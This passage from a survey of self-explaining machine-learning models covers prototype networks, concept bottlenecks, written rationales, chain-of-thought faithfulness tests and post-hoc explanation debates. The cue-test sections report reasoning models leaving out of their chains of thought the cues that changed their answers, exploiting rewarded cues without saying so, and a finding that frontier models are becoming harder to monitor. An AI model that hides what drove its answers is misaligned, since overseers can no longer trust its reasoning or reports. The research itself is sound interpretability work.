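2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch from a training image of its species. This is called projection, and it gives every prototype a real picture.
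3. The model adjusts the weights in the final sum. A penalty pushes the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasons such as "it does not look like a sparrow".

Projection could change the model's predictions because it alters the numbers the model uses. Chen and colleagues prove that correct predictions stay the same if the model was confident enough and certain other conditions hold, including that projection moves the prototypes by a small enough distance.

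On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the corresponding ordinary network to 3.5 points below, depending on the network that supplied its features. Individual ProtoPNets scored between 76.1% and 80.2%. Summing the outputs of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but readers then had three times as many prototypes to consider.

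### When similar patches do not look similar

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final sum is simple, it depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two but not the third, because the network compares patches as lists of numbers, and two patches with similar lists may look quite different to a person.

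In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that adding noise too faint for people to see can change which part of a photograph a prototype matches. In one photograph of a bird, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head, as expected. After they added the noise, the prototype matched the bird's stomach even more strongly, though the model still identified the species correctly. They tried to move any of the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another.

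Such noise is unlikely to arise by accident, so Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a more realistic problem. They saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the images came from different sources. The models were over 80% accurate on test photographs with the same compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the originals. They had learned to use compression traces to identify the species. The explanations still showed matching bird parts and did not reveal this.

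In both experiments, the similarity scores did produce the prediction, but the pictures did not show what the scores measured, much as a concept's name can fail to describe its score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had already proposed explaining the learned prototypes with a separate method, which adds a post-hoc explanation to a model meant to be interpretable without one.

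Hoffmann and colleagues tested two countermeasures rather than rejecting prototypes. Training on images with deliberately harmful noise reduced their attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34% for one network, but it also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training images from every species did much less harm to accuracy, which was 75% to 78% on both compressed and original photographs. The similarity scores also changed less between the two versions. This second countermeasure requires developers to know which misleading clue to look for.

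### Concepts from language models

Language models can reduce the work of choosing and labelling concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) used GPT-3 to propose visual concepts and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to connect them to photographs. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. ChatGPT proposed 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets, and a text-similarity model scored each training example for each concept. A language model then learned to reproduce these scores, and a weighted sum of its scores predicted the class.

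ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class separately. The method also "corrects" the training scores by setting a concept's score to zero for every text from a different class. The table shows accuracy with and without this correction, compared with RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the same task.

| Dataset | Concepts, uncorrected | Concepts, corrected | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
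| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that their models match ordinary ones, but this depends on the correction, which builds the true label into the concept scores. For example, if "strong acting" is a concept for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a training score of zero for that concept. The correction thus introduces leakage, because the model learns a score that partly means "this review is positive". Without the correction, the concept models were 0.9 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate than RoBERTa.

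The accompanying user study might not reveal the problem. In one task, people judged whether the highest-scoring texts for a concept matched its name. Positive reviews that praise the acting would pass this test, even though it leaves out negative reviews that also praise the acting.

### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues released in 2026, applies the idea to general text generation. An automatic system labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before it predicts a token, the model splits its internal state into three parts: a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, a similar sum for unnamed concepts that it learned by itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible token is therefore an exact sum:

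token score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The remainder is whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original internal state. The concepts therefore do not restrict the prediction as they do in a true bottleneck. Training randomly drops the remainder to make the model rely on the concepts. In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. Because this figure combines the two kinds, it does not show how much of a prediction a reader could understand.

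Madsen and colleagues try to limit leakage by sometimes replacing the model's concept scores with the labels during training, so that later stages cannot depend on hidden details in the scores. They make these replacements less often as training proceeds and stop by the end, because no labels are available when people use the model. A separate penalty discourages the unnamed concepts and the remainder from duplicating the named ones, but it detects only linear relationships, and Mahinpei and colleagues had found that concept scores can leak even when they are uncorrelated.

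Users can strengthen a concept to change what Steerling-8B writes. In a test of 72 concepts after the main training run, a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for writing quality. Strengthening a concept scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while asking for it in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. Further training, which included making such changes, raised the scores for strengthening to 1.25 and 1.06.

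On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with differences in data and training. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the loss in performance from adding the layer did not grow with scale. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only about 4% in one the size of Steerling-8B.

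## Models that write their reasons in words

Concept scores and prototypes restrict explanations to a fixed set of names or pictures. A written sentence can give a reason that nobody listed in advance, and can draw on background knowledge that the input does not contain. For example, a model reads "Two doctors perform surgery on patient" and must decide whether this implies that the doctors are operating on a man. It doesn't, because not every patient is a man, and highlighting the word "patient" would not convey that reason.

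The e-SNLI dataset, which Oana-Maria Camburu and others published in 2018, builds on about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. Crowd workers wrote a sentence to explain each label, and a network that learns from these sentences can label a new pair and write a reason for the label. Today's language models don't need such a dataset, because a user can ask them for an explanation.

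### What the answer depends on

A model can write its reason before the answer, after it, or as part of the same output. The arrangement determines what the reason and the answer can each depend on.

| Arrangement | The reason can depend on | The answer can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: one network writes the reason, another answers from it | the question | the reason only |
| Chain of thought: written steps, then the answer | the question | the question and the steps |
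| Predict first, explain afterwards | the question and the answer | the question |
| Joint output: one network learns to write the label and then the reason | the question and the label | the question |

Only the pipeline forces the answer to come from the reason. Even then, the network that writes the reason may determine the answer first. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) points out that this network has to predict the answer implicitly, because a good reason depends on the answer it supports.

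The wording of the reason can then reveal the label. People who wrote explanations for e-SNLI often used "X implies Y" for entailment, "just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "one cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. A network could predict the label from these patterns without using X or Y, much as a predictor can learn a selector's code.

Pipelines also work badly when the reason doesn't stand on its own. One question in the tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The human explanation is that this usually indicates a good time, which adds to the question without repeating it. On a set of such commonsense questions, a network that received only the human explanations chose the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for one that also received the questions. On e-SNLI, whose annotators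 were told to write self-contained explanations, the gap was only about one point.

In chain of thought, a language model *M* first writes a series of steps *c* in response to a question *x*, then produces an answer *y*:

*c* ~ *M*(· | *x*), then *y* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*).

The question still appears in the second expression, so the answer need not depend on the steps. The steps may carry out the calculation that leads to the answer, or they may only argue for an answer that something else in the question already determined. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write long chains of thought. Writing out steps often improves their answers, but the steps may still omit something that influenced those answers.

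### Contradictory explanations from one model

One way to test written reasons is to look for contradictions. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, did this with a pipeline trained on e-SNLI:

1. They trained a second network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis.
2. They turned each of the pipeline's explanations into a contradictory one by deleting "not" or changing the sentence pattern. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".
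3. They asked the backwards network for a hypothesis that might lead to the contradictory explanation.
4. They gave this hypothesis to the pipeline and checked whether it wrote exactly that explanation.

In one case, the premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the pipeline predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis that he is outside, it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

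Starting from 9,824 test cases, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or one for every 22 test cases. The search missed any contradiction that the pipeline worded differently. But three manual searches found none, so ordinary users might seldom notice the problem.

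A contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that recognizes a dog in a photograph when answering one question and misses it when answering another. Its two explanations would contradict each other, yet each could describe what the model did. The snowboarding case is better evidence of an unreliable model than of an unfaithful explanation, because the pipeline predicted each label from the explanation alone, so the false claim about snowboarding did lead to the wrong label.

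### Whether labels and reasons fail together

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested joint models, in which one network produces both the label and the explanation rather than passing the explanation to a separate network. They fine-tuned T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to write the label first and then the explanation. If the same processes produce both, disturbing the model should affect both.

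They added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's internal representation of the question. They measured the quality of the reasons by how much each set improved another network's accuracy. On one set of commonsense questions, labels and reasons both held up until the variance of the noise reached 15, and both had collapsed by 20. At a variance of 15, the model still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it produced broken text that included "a hamburger is a hamburger".

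Noise that turns a network's output into nonsense would probably spoil any two tasks it was trained on, whether or not they were connected. The other test by Wiegreffe and colleagues is more specific. They identified the words that most affected the label, masked them, and retrained the model. This made the reasons worse than masking random words did. Masking the words that most affected the reasons also made the labels less accurate.

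But a model could use the same words in two separate processes, one that chooses the label and one that writes a plausible reason. "Hamburger" and "friends" are relevant both to answering the question and to justifying the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe their tests as checking necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness.

### Cues that change the answer

In a more direct test, researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a cue that ought not to matter but points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the cue probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the cue.

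Miles Turpin and others introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that an opinion attributed to an expert, or a pattern in the example answers, could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue were longer on average than those that included it. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for exploiting cues during training, but the models' chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

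In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 questions, and the cues changed 10,276 answers. The chain of thought acknowledged the cue in between 39.7% of these cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Across models, the rate was 53.9% for cues that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

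These rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young classified the same cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who can read the chain of thought. A keyword search found references to the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognize the cue's influence and suppress it. The search can't establish this, because it also counts passing references to a cue, and a short answer leaves out many things without any attempt to hide them.

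Some cues are harder to use without writing anything down, such as one that reveals the suggested option only after some arithmetic. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests eleven models on several kinds of such cues. Models tended to write out how they used a cue even when they could have worked it out silently. Nobody had told them to hide it, so the result does not show what they would do under pressure to do so. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

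### Is an unmentioned cue a sign of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network spreads its computation over many internal values, so any readable account must leave something out. They tested three small language models with three kinds of cue: a professor's opinion, a label hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the cue.

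They then applied other tests to these failures. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the written steps had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Another test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn individual steps. For the same model, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

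Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the cue. For the professor's opinion, it reached about 0.9 with 16 chains for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For metadata and black squares, more chains made little difference, so those omissions look systematic rather than the result of limited space.

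Even with the figure of 0.9, most chains of thought could leave out the cue. If each had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about 89%, but someone who read only one explanation would still miss the cue 87% of the time.

The three-dot test shows that the steps influenced the answer, but not that they describe what the answer depended on. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for C that doesn't mention the professor, and the argument leads it to choose C. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned cues can influence answers through the written steps in this way. The reader doesn't learn that the model would have argued for B if the professor had preferred B. Because the steps omit what changed the answer, the explanation is seriously unfaithful even if every step is sound.

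### Comparing explanations with internal representations

Cue tests check what a model leaves out of its explanation. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks whether what a model does mention appears in its internal workings. It uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A model can first find the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country, Sweden. After answering, the model explains how it reached the answer.

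Bhan and colleagues used another language model to extract the name of the intermediate person or thing from the explanation. They translated the tested model's internal states at the relevant point in the question into words, and counted the explanation as faithful if the name appeared in any of the translations. The table shows the results for correct answers, which made up 7% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

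| Model | Explanation gave the right intermediate | Internal states contained the right intermediate | Explanation counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

All four models gave the right intermediate more often in their explanations than the test found it in their internal states. In some cases, a model may have linked *Persona* directly to Sweden and worked out the director only when writing its explanation. The test may also have missed some names that were present. Even when it did find a name inside a network, that does not show that the network used the name to reach its answer.

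Bhan and colleagues used a test that does address cause and effect, on models that classify news articles and legal documents. They removed each concept named in the explanation from the model's internal states and measured how the probability of the predicted class changed. When the prediction was correct, 53% to 96% of the concepts had a measurable effect, depending on the model and dataset. The largest model's explanations were not the most faithful on either dataset.

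The score is the share of *stated* concepts that matter, so omissions don't lower it. If a prediction rests on three concepts and the explanation names only one, the explanation still gets a perfect score. A model that never mentioned a professor's opinion could do well on this test and fail every cue test.

Bhan and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal states that partly separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Pushing the states in that direction while a model wrote its explanation made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful. This figure counts only explanations that were unfaithful to begin with, so it doesn't measure the net gain.

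### Training on one-word explanations

People can't write the training data for faithful explanations, because the right explanation depends on what a particular model did. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, derived the data from the model's own behaviour. They hid one word of a text at a time and measured its influence:

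influence of *w* = *p*(prediction | full text) − *p*(prediction | text without *w*).

In "I hate waking up early", the word that most influences a model's prediction might be "hate". Doi and colleagues used the most influential word in a text to build explanations in three styles. The model had to name the word, copy the text with the word blacked out, or replace the word to reverse the prediction, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation passed if making the corresponding change to the text altered the model's prediction. The table shows the percentage of a 13-billion-parameter model's explanations that passed before and after training.

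| Style | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Black out the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Replace the word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

When results from a smaller model are included, the scores rose in 15 of 18 settings. Many still look low, but the test limits how high they can go. There are only two sentiment labels, so if hiding the most influential word doesn't change the prediction, hiding any other single word won't either. In a sample of the training texts, hiding the most influential word changed the larger model's prediction only 30% of the time. Every one-word explanation fails on the rest, so the trained model's 25.5% is close to the most it could achieve.

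Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks and styles of explanation. A model trained to name influential words for sentiment also did better on sentence pairs and news topics, by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points. It also improved at blacking out and replacing words, though it had practised neither. But training in blacking out or replacing words transferred poorly to new tasks.

Doi and colleagues accurately call their training explanations "pseudo-faithful". The training data and the test both depend on what happens when a word is removed, so the model learns to predict the effect of removing it. A model can also pass the test more often if its predictions become easier to change. After the larger model learned to name words for news topics, its accuracy on that task fell from 81.5% to 59.7%, so part of its higher score may reflect less stable predictions.

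### Rewarding models for mentioning what changed their answers

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the cue test into a training signal. They made one change to each question, either inserting a word or adding an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The explanation should then mention "secretly".

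The model receives a reward of 1 if it mentions a change that altered its answer or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. For each question, it writes 16 explanations, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the changes in the data altered the answer, so always mentioning the change gets no higher an average reward than never mentioning it.

The main measure is the correlation between whether a change altered the answer and whether the explanation mentions the change. If 50 of 100 changes alter the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. A score of zero means the mentions are unrelated to the changes' effects. Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on new questions of the same kind and on other tasks.

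| Change | Model | Same tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | Llama | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Inserted word | Qwen | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Stated opinion | Llama | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Stated opinion | Qwen | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The gains on familiar tasks were large. Transfer to other tasks was strong only for Qwen with stated opinions, although Cheah and colleagues describe it as consistent. With inserted words, neither model scored above 0.1 on other tasks.

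Training on one kind of change helped little with the other. The text of the paper gives a score of 0.178 for Llama when it was trained on inserted words and tested on opinions, and suggests that the model learned a general rule about disclosure. But the detailed results list that score under the opposite case, training on opinions and testing on inserted words. For the case described in the text, they show a rise from 0.038 to only 0.057, which is within the margin of error.

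Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a change had altered their decision. The models got better at this but still left the change out of their explanations. Detecting an influence and reporting it therefore seem to need separate training.

The reward is a proxy for faithfulness, because it checks only whether a word appears in the explanation. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options made Llama choose a different option. The trained model explained that Remy would not worry about organizing the directions in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward, although a reader would not learn from it that the word had changed the answer. The rest of the explanation could be false without affecting the reward.

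The training data also became outdated as training went on. Cheah and colleagues tested the original model to find which changes altered its answer, but those changes might not alter the trained model's answer. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

### Do these tests suit language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models. It proposes judging explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, but concedes that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Some test of faithfulness is therefore still necessary, and the paper's three objections to existing tests are better seen as requirements for a good one.

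Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Researchers can remove the randomness, as Doi and Cheah and their colleagues did, or ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

Trivial changes to the input, such as removing a comma, can also alter a model's answer. A test that treats two similar inputs as equivalent will then give the wrong result. But if the comma did decide the answer, an explanation that cites only sensible reasons is unfaithful. Testers can measure how often this happens by making irrelevant changes as a control. They can also avoid artificial edits, as Mayne and colleagues did when they measured how well explanations from 18 models helped observers predict answers to other questions.

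The remaining objection is that a model may rely on what it learned in training and ignore the evidence in the text. Its prediction may then stay the same when testers remove the words it cited. *From Plausible to Actionable* concedes that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness, since the explanation cited words that made no difference. It is not proof, because the remaining words may support the same label, as in "superb and deeply moving". Testers can tell the two cases apart by removing all the evidence for the label. If the prediction still doesn't change, the model was probably not relying on the review, and an explanation that cites "superb" is wrong.

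## Self-generated and post-hoc explanations compared

Every kind of self-explaining model can give an explanation that does not match its prediction. Such a model may still be a better choice than a black box with a post-hoc explanation, because post-hoc explanations fail too. The best-known argument for that choice is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

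### An imitation is either wrong or unnecessary

Rudin's argument is about a common kind of post-hoc explanation, a simple second model that imitates a black box. If the imitation is completely faithful, it is the original model in readable form, so nobody needs the black box. Otherwise, it misdescribes the black box on some inputs. She concludes that "explanations must be wrong". An imitation that matches 90% of the black box's predictions is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong has reason to distrust them all.

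A post-hoc model can match every prediction of the original model while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can largely reproduce the scores of one that doesn't.

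An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph for which the highlighted pixels look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The highlights show which part of the image affected the output, but not how the network used it.

### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, but a statement about part of a model's behaviour can be short and exactly true. For example, the smallest error-free decision set for the ten invented patients predicts asthma for anyone with an allergy. This statement describes the model's predictions exactly for those patients, though it leaves out everyone else. A solver can prove such statements about a finished model, as it does when it computes minimal sufficient explanations, which makes them post-hoc explanations.

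Rudin's argument also doesn't apply to summaries. A SHAP value, if computed exactly, is a correct average of how a feature changes the output. It misleads only when a reader takes it for a description of the calculation. Rudin herself proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Much of her argument still holds in practice, though. Solvers can prove statements about rules and trees quickly, but such proofs are much harder for large neural networks, and most explanations of those networks are approximations.

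Rudin's argument supports only some self-explaining models. Rudin writes that inherently interpretable models provide explanations that are faithful to what they compute. This is true of a rule that decides a case on its own, and of the graphs in an additive model. But the sentences a model selects or the reasons it writes to explain its output are far simpler than the model itself, so treating them as a full account of the model is the mistake Rudin describes.

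### The case for post-hoc methods

In their 2024 paper on paradigms of interpretability, Madsen and colleagues explain why companies use post-hoc methods even for insurance and loans. Most start with a ready-made model and think about explanations later. They rarely have the expertise to build a custom interpretable network, and basic interpretable models such as decision trees do not perform as well as pre-trained language models. A method that works on any model is therefore useful to them now.

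A post-hoc explanation doesn't have to be reliable if someone checks what it suggests. In drug discovery, it may point to a region of the genome, and a laboratory experiment can then test whether the region matters. In hiring, it may highlight "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club", and an auditor can change the word and see whether the recommendation changes. Fairness statistics would miss biases that nobody had thought to measure. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer and accepted only candidates with programming experience.

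Madsen and colleagues also see problems with post-hoc methods. Feature-importance methods often disagree with each other, and their faithfulness varies with the task and the model. Theoretical work suggests that a general solution may be impossible. Madsen and colleagues instead propose training models to be easy to explain afterwards.

One approach trains the model until a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random subsets of features, is an early example. Another approach, used for Steerling-8B, trains the model on partly masked texts. This makes removing the words an explanation cites a fairer test of that explanation. An algorithm can also search for the explanation that does best on this test. Researchers have done this with standard language models such as RoBERTa, without changing their architecture.

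This approach fixes a flaw in the removal test, but once an algorithm has searched for the highest score, the score is no longer independent evidence. The result shows that removing the cited words changes the prediction. Another test would have to show whether those words affect the prediction in the way a reader would suppose.

### The same rules as a model and as an imitation

Decision sets allow a cleaner comparison because the same kind of rule can either be the model or approximate one. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, fitted decision sets to black boxes with a method called BETA. Its rules have an outer condition that selects a subgroup, such as men under 50, and inner rules that describe the black box's predictions for that subgroup. One inner rule for these men is "if past depression, insomnia, melancholy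 and tiredness, then depression".

BETA's objective resembles that of the 2016 decision sets. It has five weighted terms, which favour:

- few conditions in total
- few features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule
- little overlap between rules
- many cases that at least one rule covers
- few disagreements with the black box.

There are also fixed limits on the number of rules, their length and the number of subgroups. The important change is in the last term. If *B*(*x*) is the black box's label for case *x*, and rule *i* predicts class *c*ᵢ, then

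disagreement = Σᵢ (number of cases *x* that rule *i* covers with *B*(*x*) ≠ *c*ᵢ).

Replacing *B*(*x*) with the true label gives the penalty for incorrect cover in the 2016 objective. In the invented data, the rule "if the patient smokes, then lung cancer" is wrong about patients 4, 5 and 6. Suppose a neural network is wrong only about patient 6, whom it diagnoses with lung cancer. The rule then disagrees with the network only about patients 4 and 5, since a good imitation has to copy the network's mistake about patient 6.

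The search comes with a guarantee of about a fifth of the best possible score, which is uninformative for the same reason as the earlier 2/5. Its proof assumes that a smaller permitted set can always add some rule from a larger one without breaking the limits, which is false when the number of subgroups is limited. If the limit is three, a set with one rule in each of three subgroups cannot add any rule from a set with four rules in a fourth subgroup.

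The evidence therefore has to come from measured agreement. BETA imitated a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression, using records of about 33,000 people. With an average of ten conditions each, BETA's rules gave the same label as the network about 85% of the time. Other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well. BETA reached this level with five subgroups, while LIME needed about 20 local models. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents BETA's successor, MUSE, which uses the same objective and lets users choose the features that define the subgroups. MUSE reportedly agreed with the model it explained about 80% of the time at ten conditions per rule.

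These figures are hard to judge because neither paper reports how well a trivial explanation would have done. If the network classified 70% of people as healthy, an explanation that classified everyone as healthy would agree with it 70% of the time.

At 85% agreement, the rules give a different label from the network for about 5,000 of the 33,000 people. If the network classes a woman as depressed but the rules class her as healthy, the rules give a reason for a label the network did not give. Her doctor can detect this by comparing the two labels, which partly answers Rudin's worry about not knowing which explanations are wrong. But the woman still has no explanation of the network's decision. For the other 28,000 people the labels match, but the reasons may still differ, as in the COMPAS example.

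If the clinic used the rules as its model instead of the network, it would class the woman as healthy, and the rules would give the actual reason, apart from the usual problems with defaults and conflicts. The label could still be wrong. Where the network is right and the rules are wrong, patients would get a wrong diagnosis instead of a correct one with a false explanation.

A user study of both methods does not settle which risk is greater. Thirty-three people each answered five questions about how the network would classify certain patients. They were right 94.5% of the time with the two-level rules, 89.2% with ordinary decision sets and 83.7% with Bayesian decision lists. However, the researchers marked the answers against the rules, not the network, so a participant could get every question right and still be wrong about how the network classifies 15% or more of patients.

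### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring observers against the model itself. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. From each dataset, they took 1,000 pairs of similar cases. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about the first case and explains its answer.
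2. A second language model, the predictor, sees the answer but not the explanation, and predicts what the first model will say about the second case.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction again with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the question about the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Both cases are real records, not artificial edits, and they usually differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

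gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Dividing by the room for improvement makes the scores comparable when some models are easier to predict than others.

All 18 models had positive gains on average across five predictors, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. Larger Qwen models did better, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only slightly when it reasoned for longer, and GPT-5.2 did not improve.

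Many explanations failed in ways the averages don't show. For the ten models with reported figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Gains averaged 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma models had negative gains. One scored −30.4%, which means its explanations made predictions considerably worse.

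Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew each model's most likely answers could have reached a gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for another. The measured gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains only part of the gap.

The gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised the weakest predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%, closing 34% and 23% of the gap to 100%. Without explanations, predictors too often predicted that the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a general reminder that the model's answer will probably stay the same.

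### What an outside model can explain

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers contain information about the model that another model's explanations lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family and excluded predictors related to either model.

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
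|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better than an outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. Some models may have benefited from access to their own reasoning steps, but the Gemma models do not write such steps and still had an advantage. This is evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the particular model.

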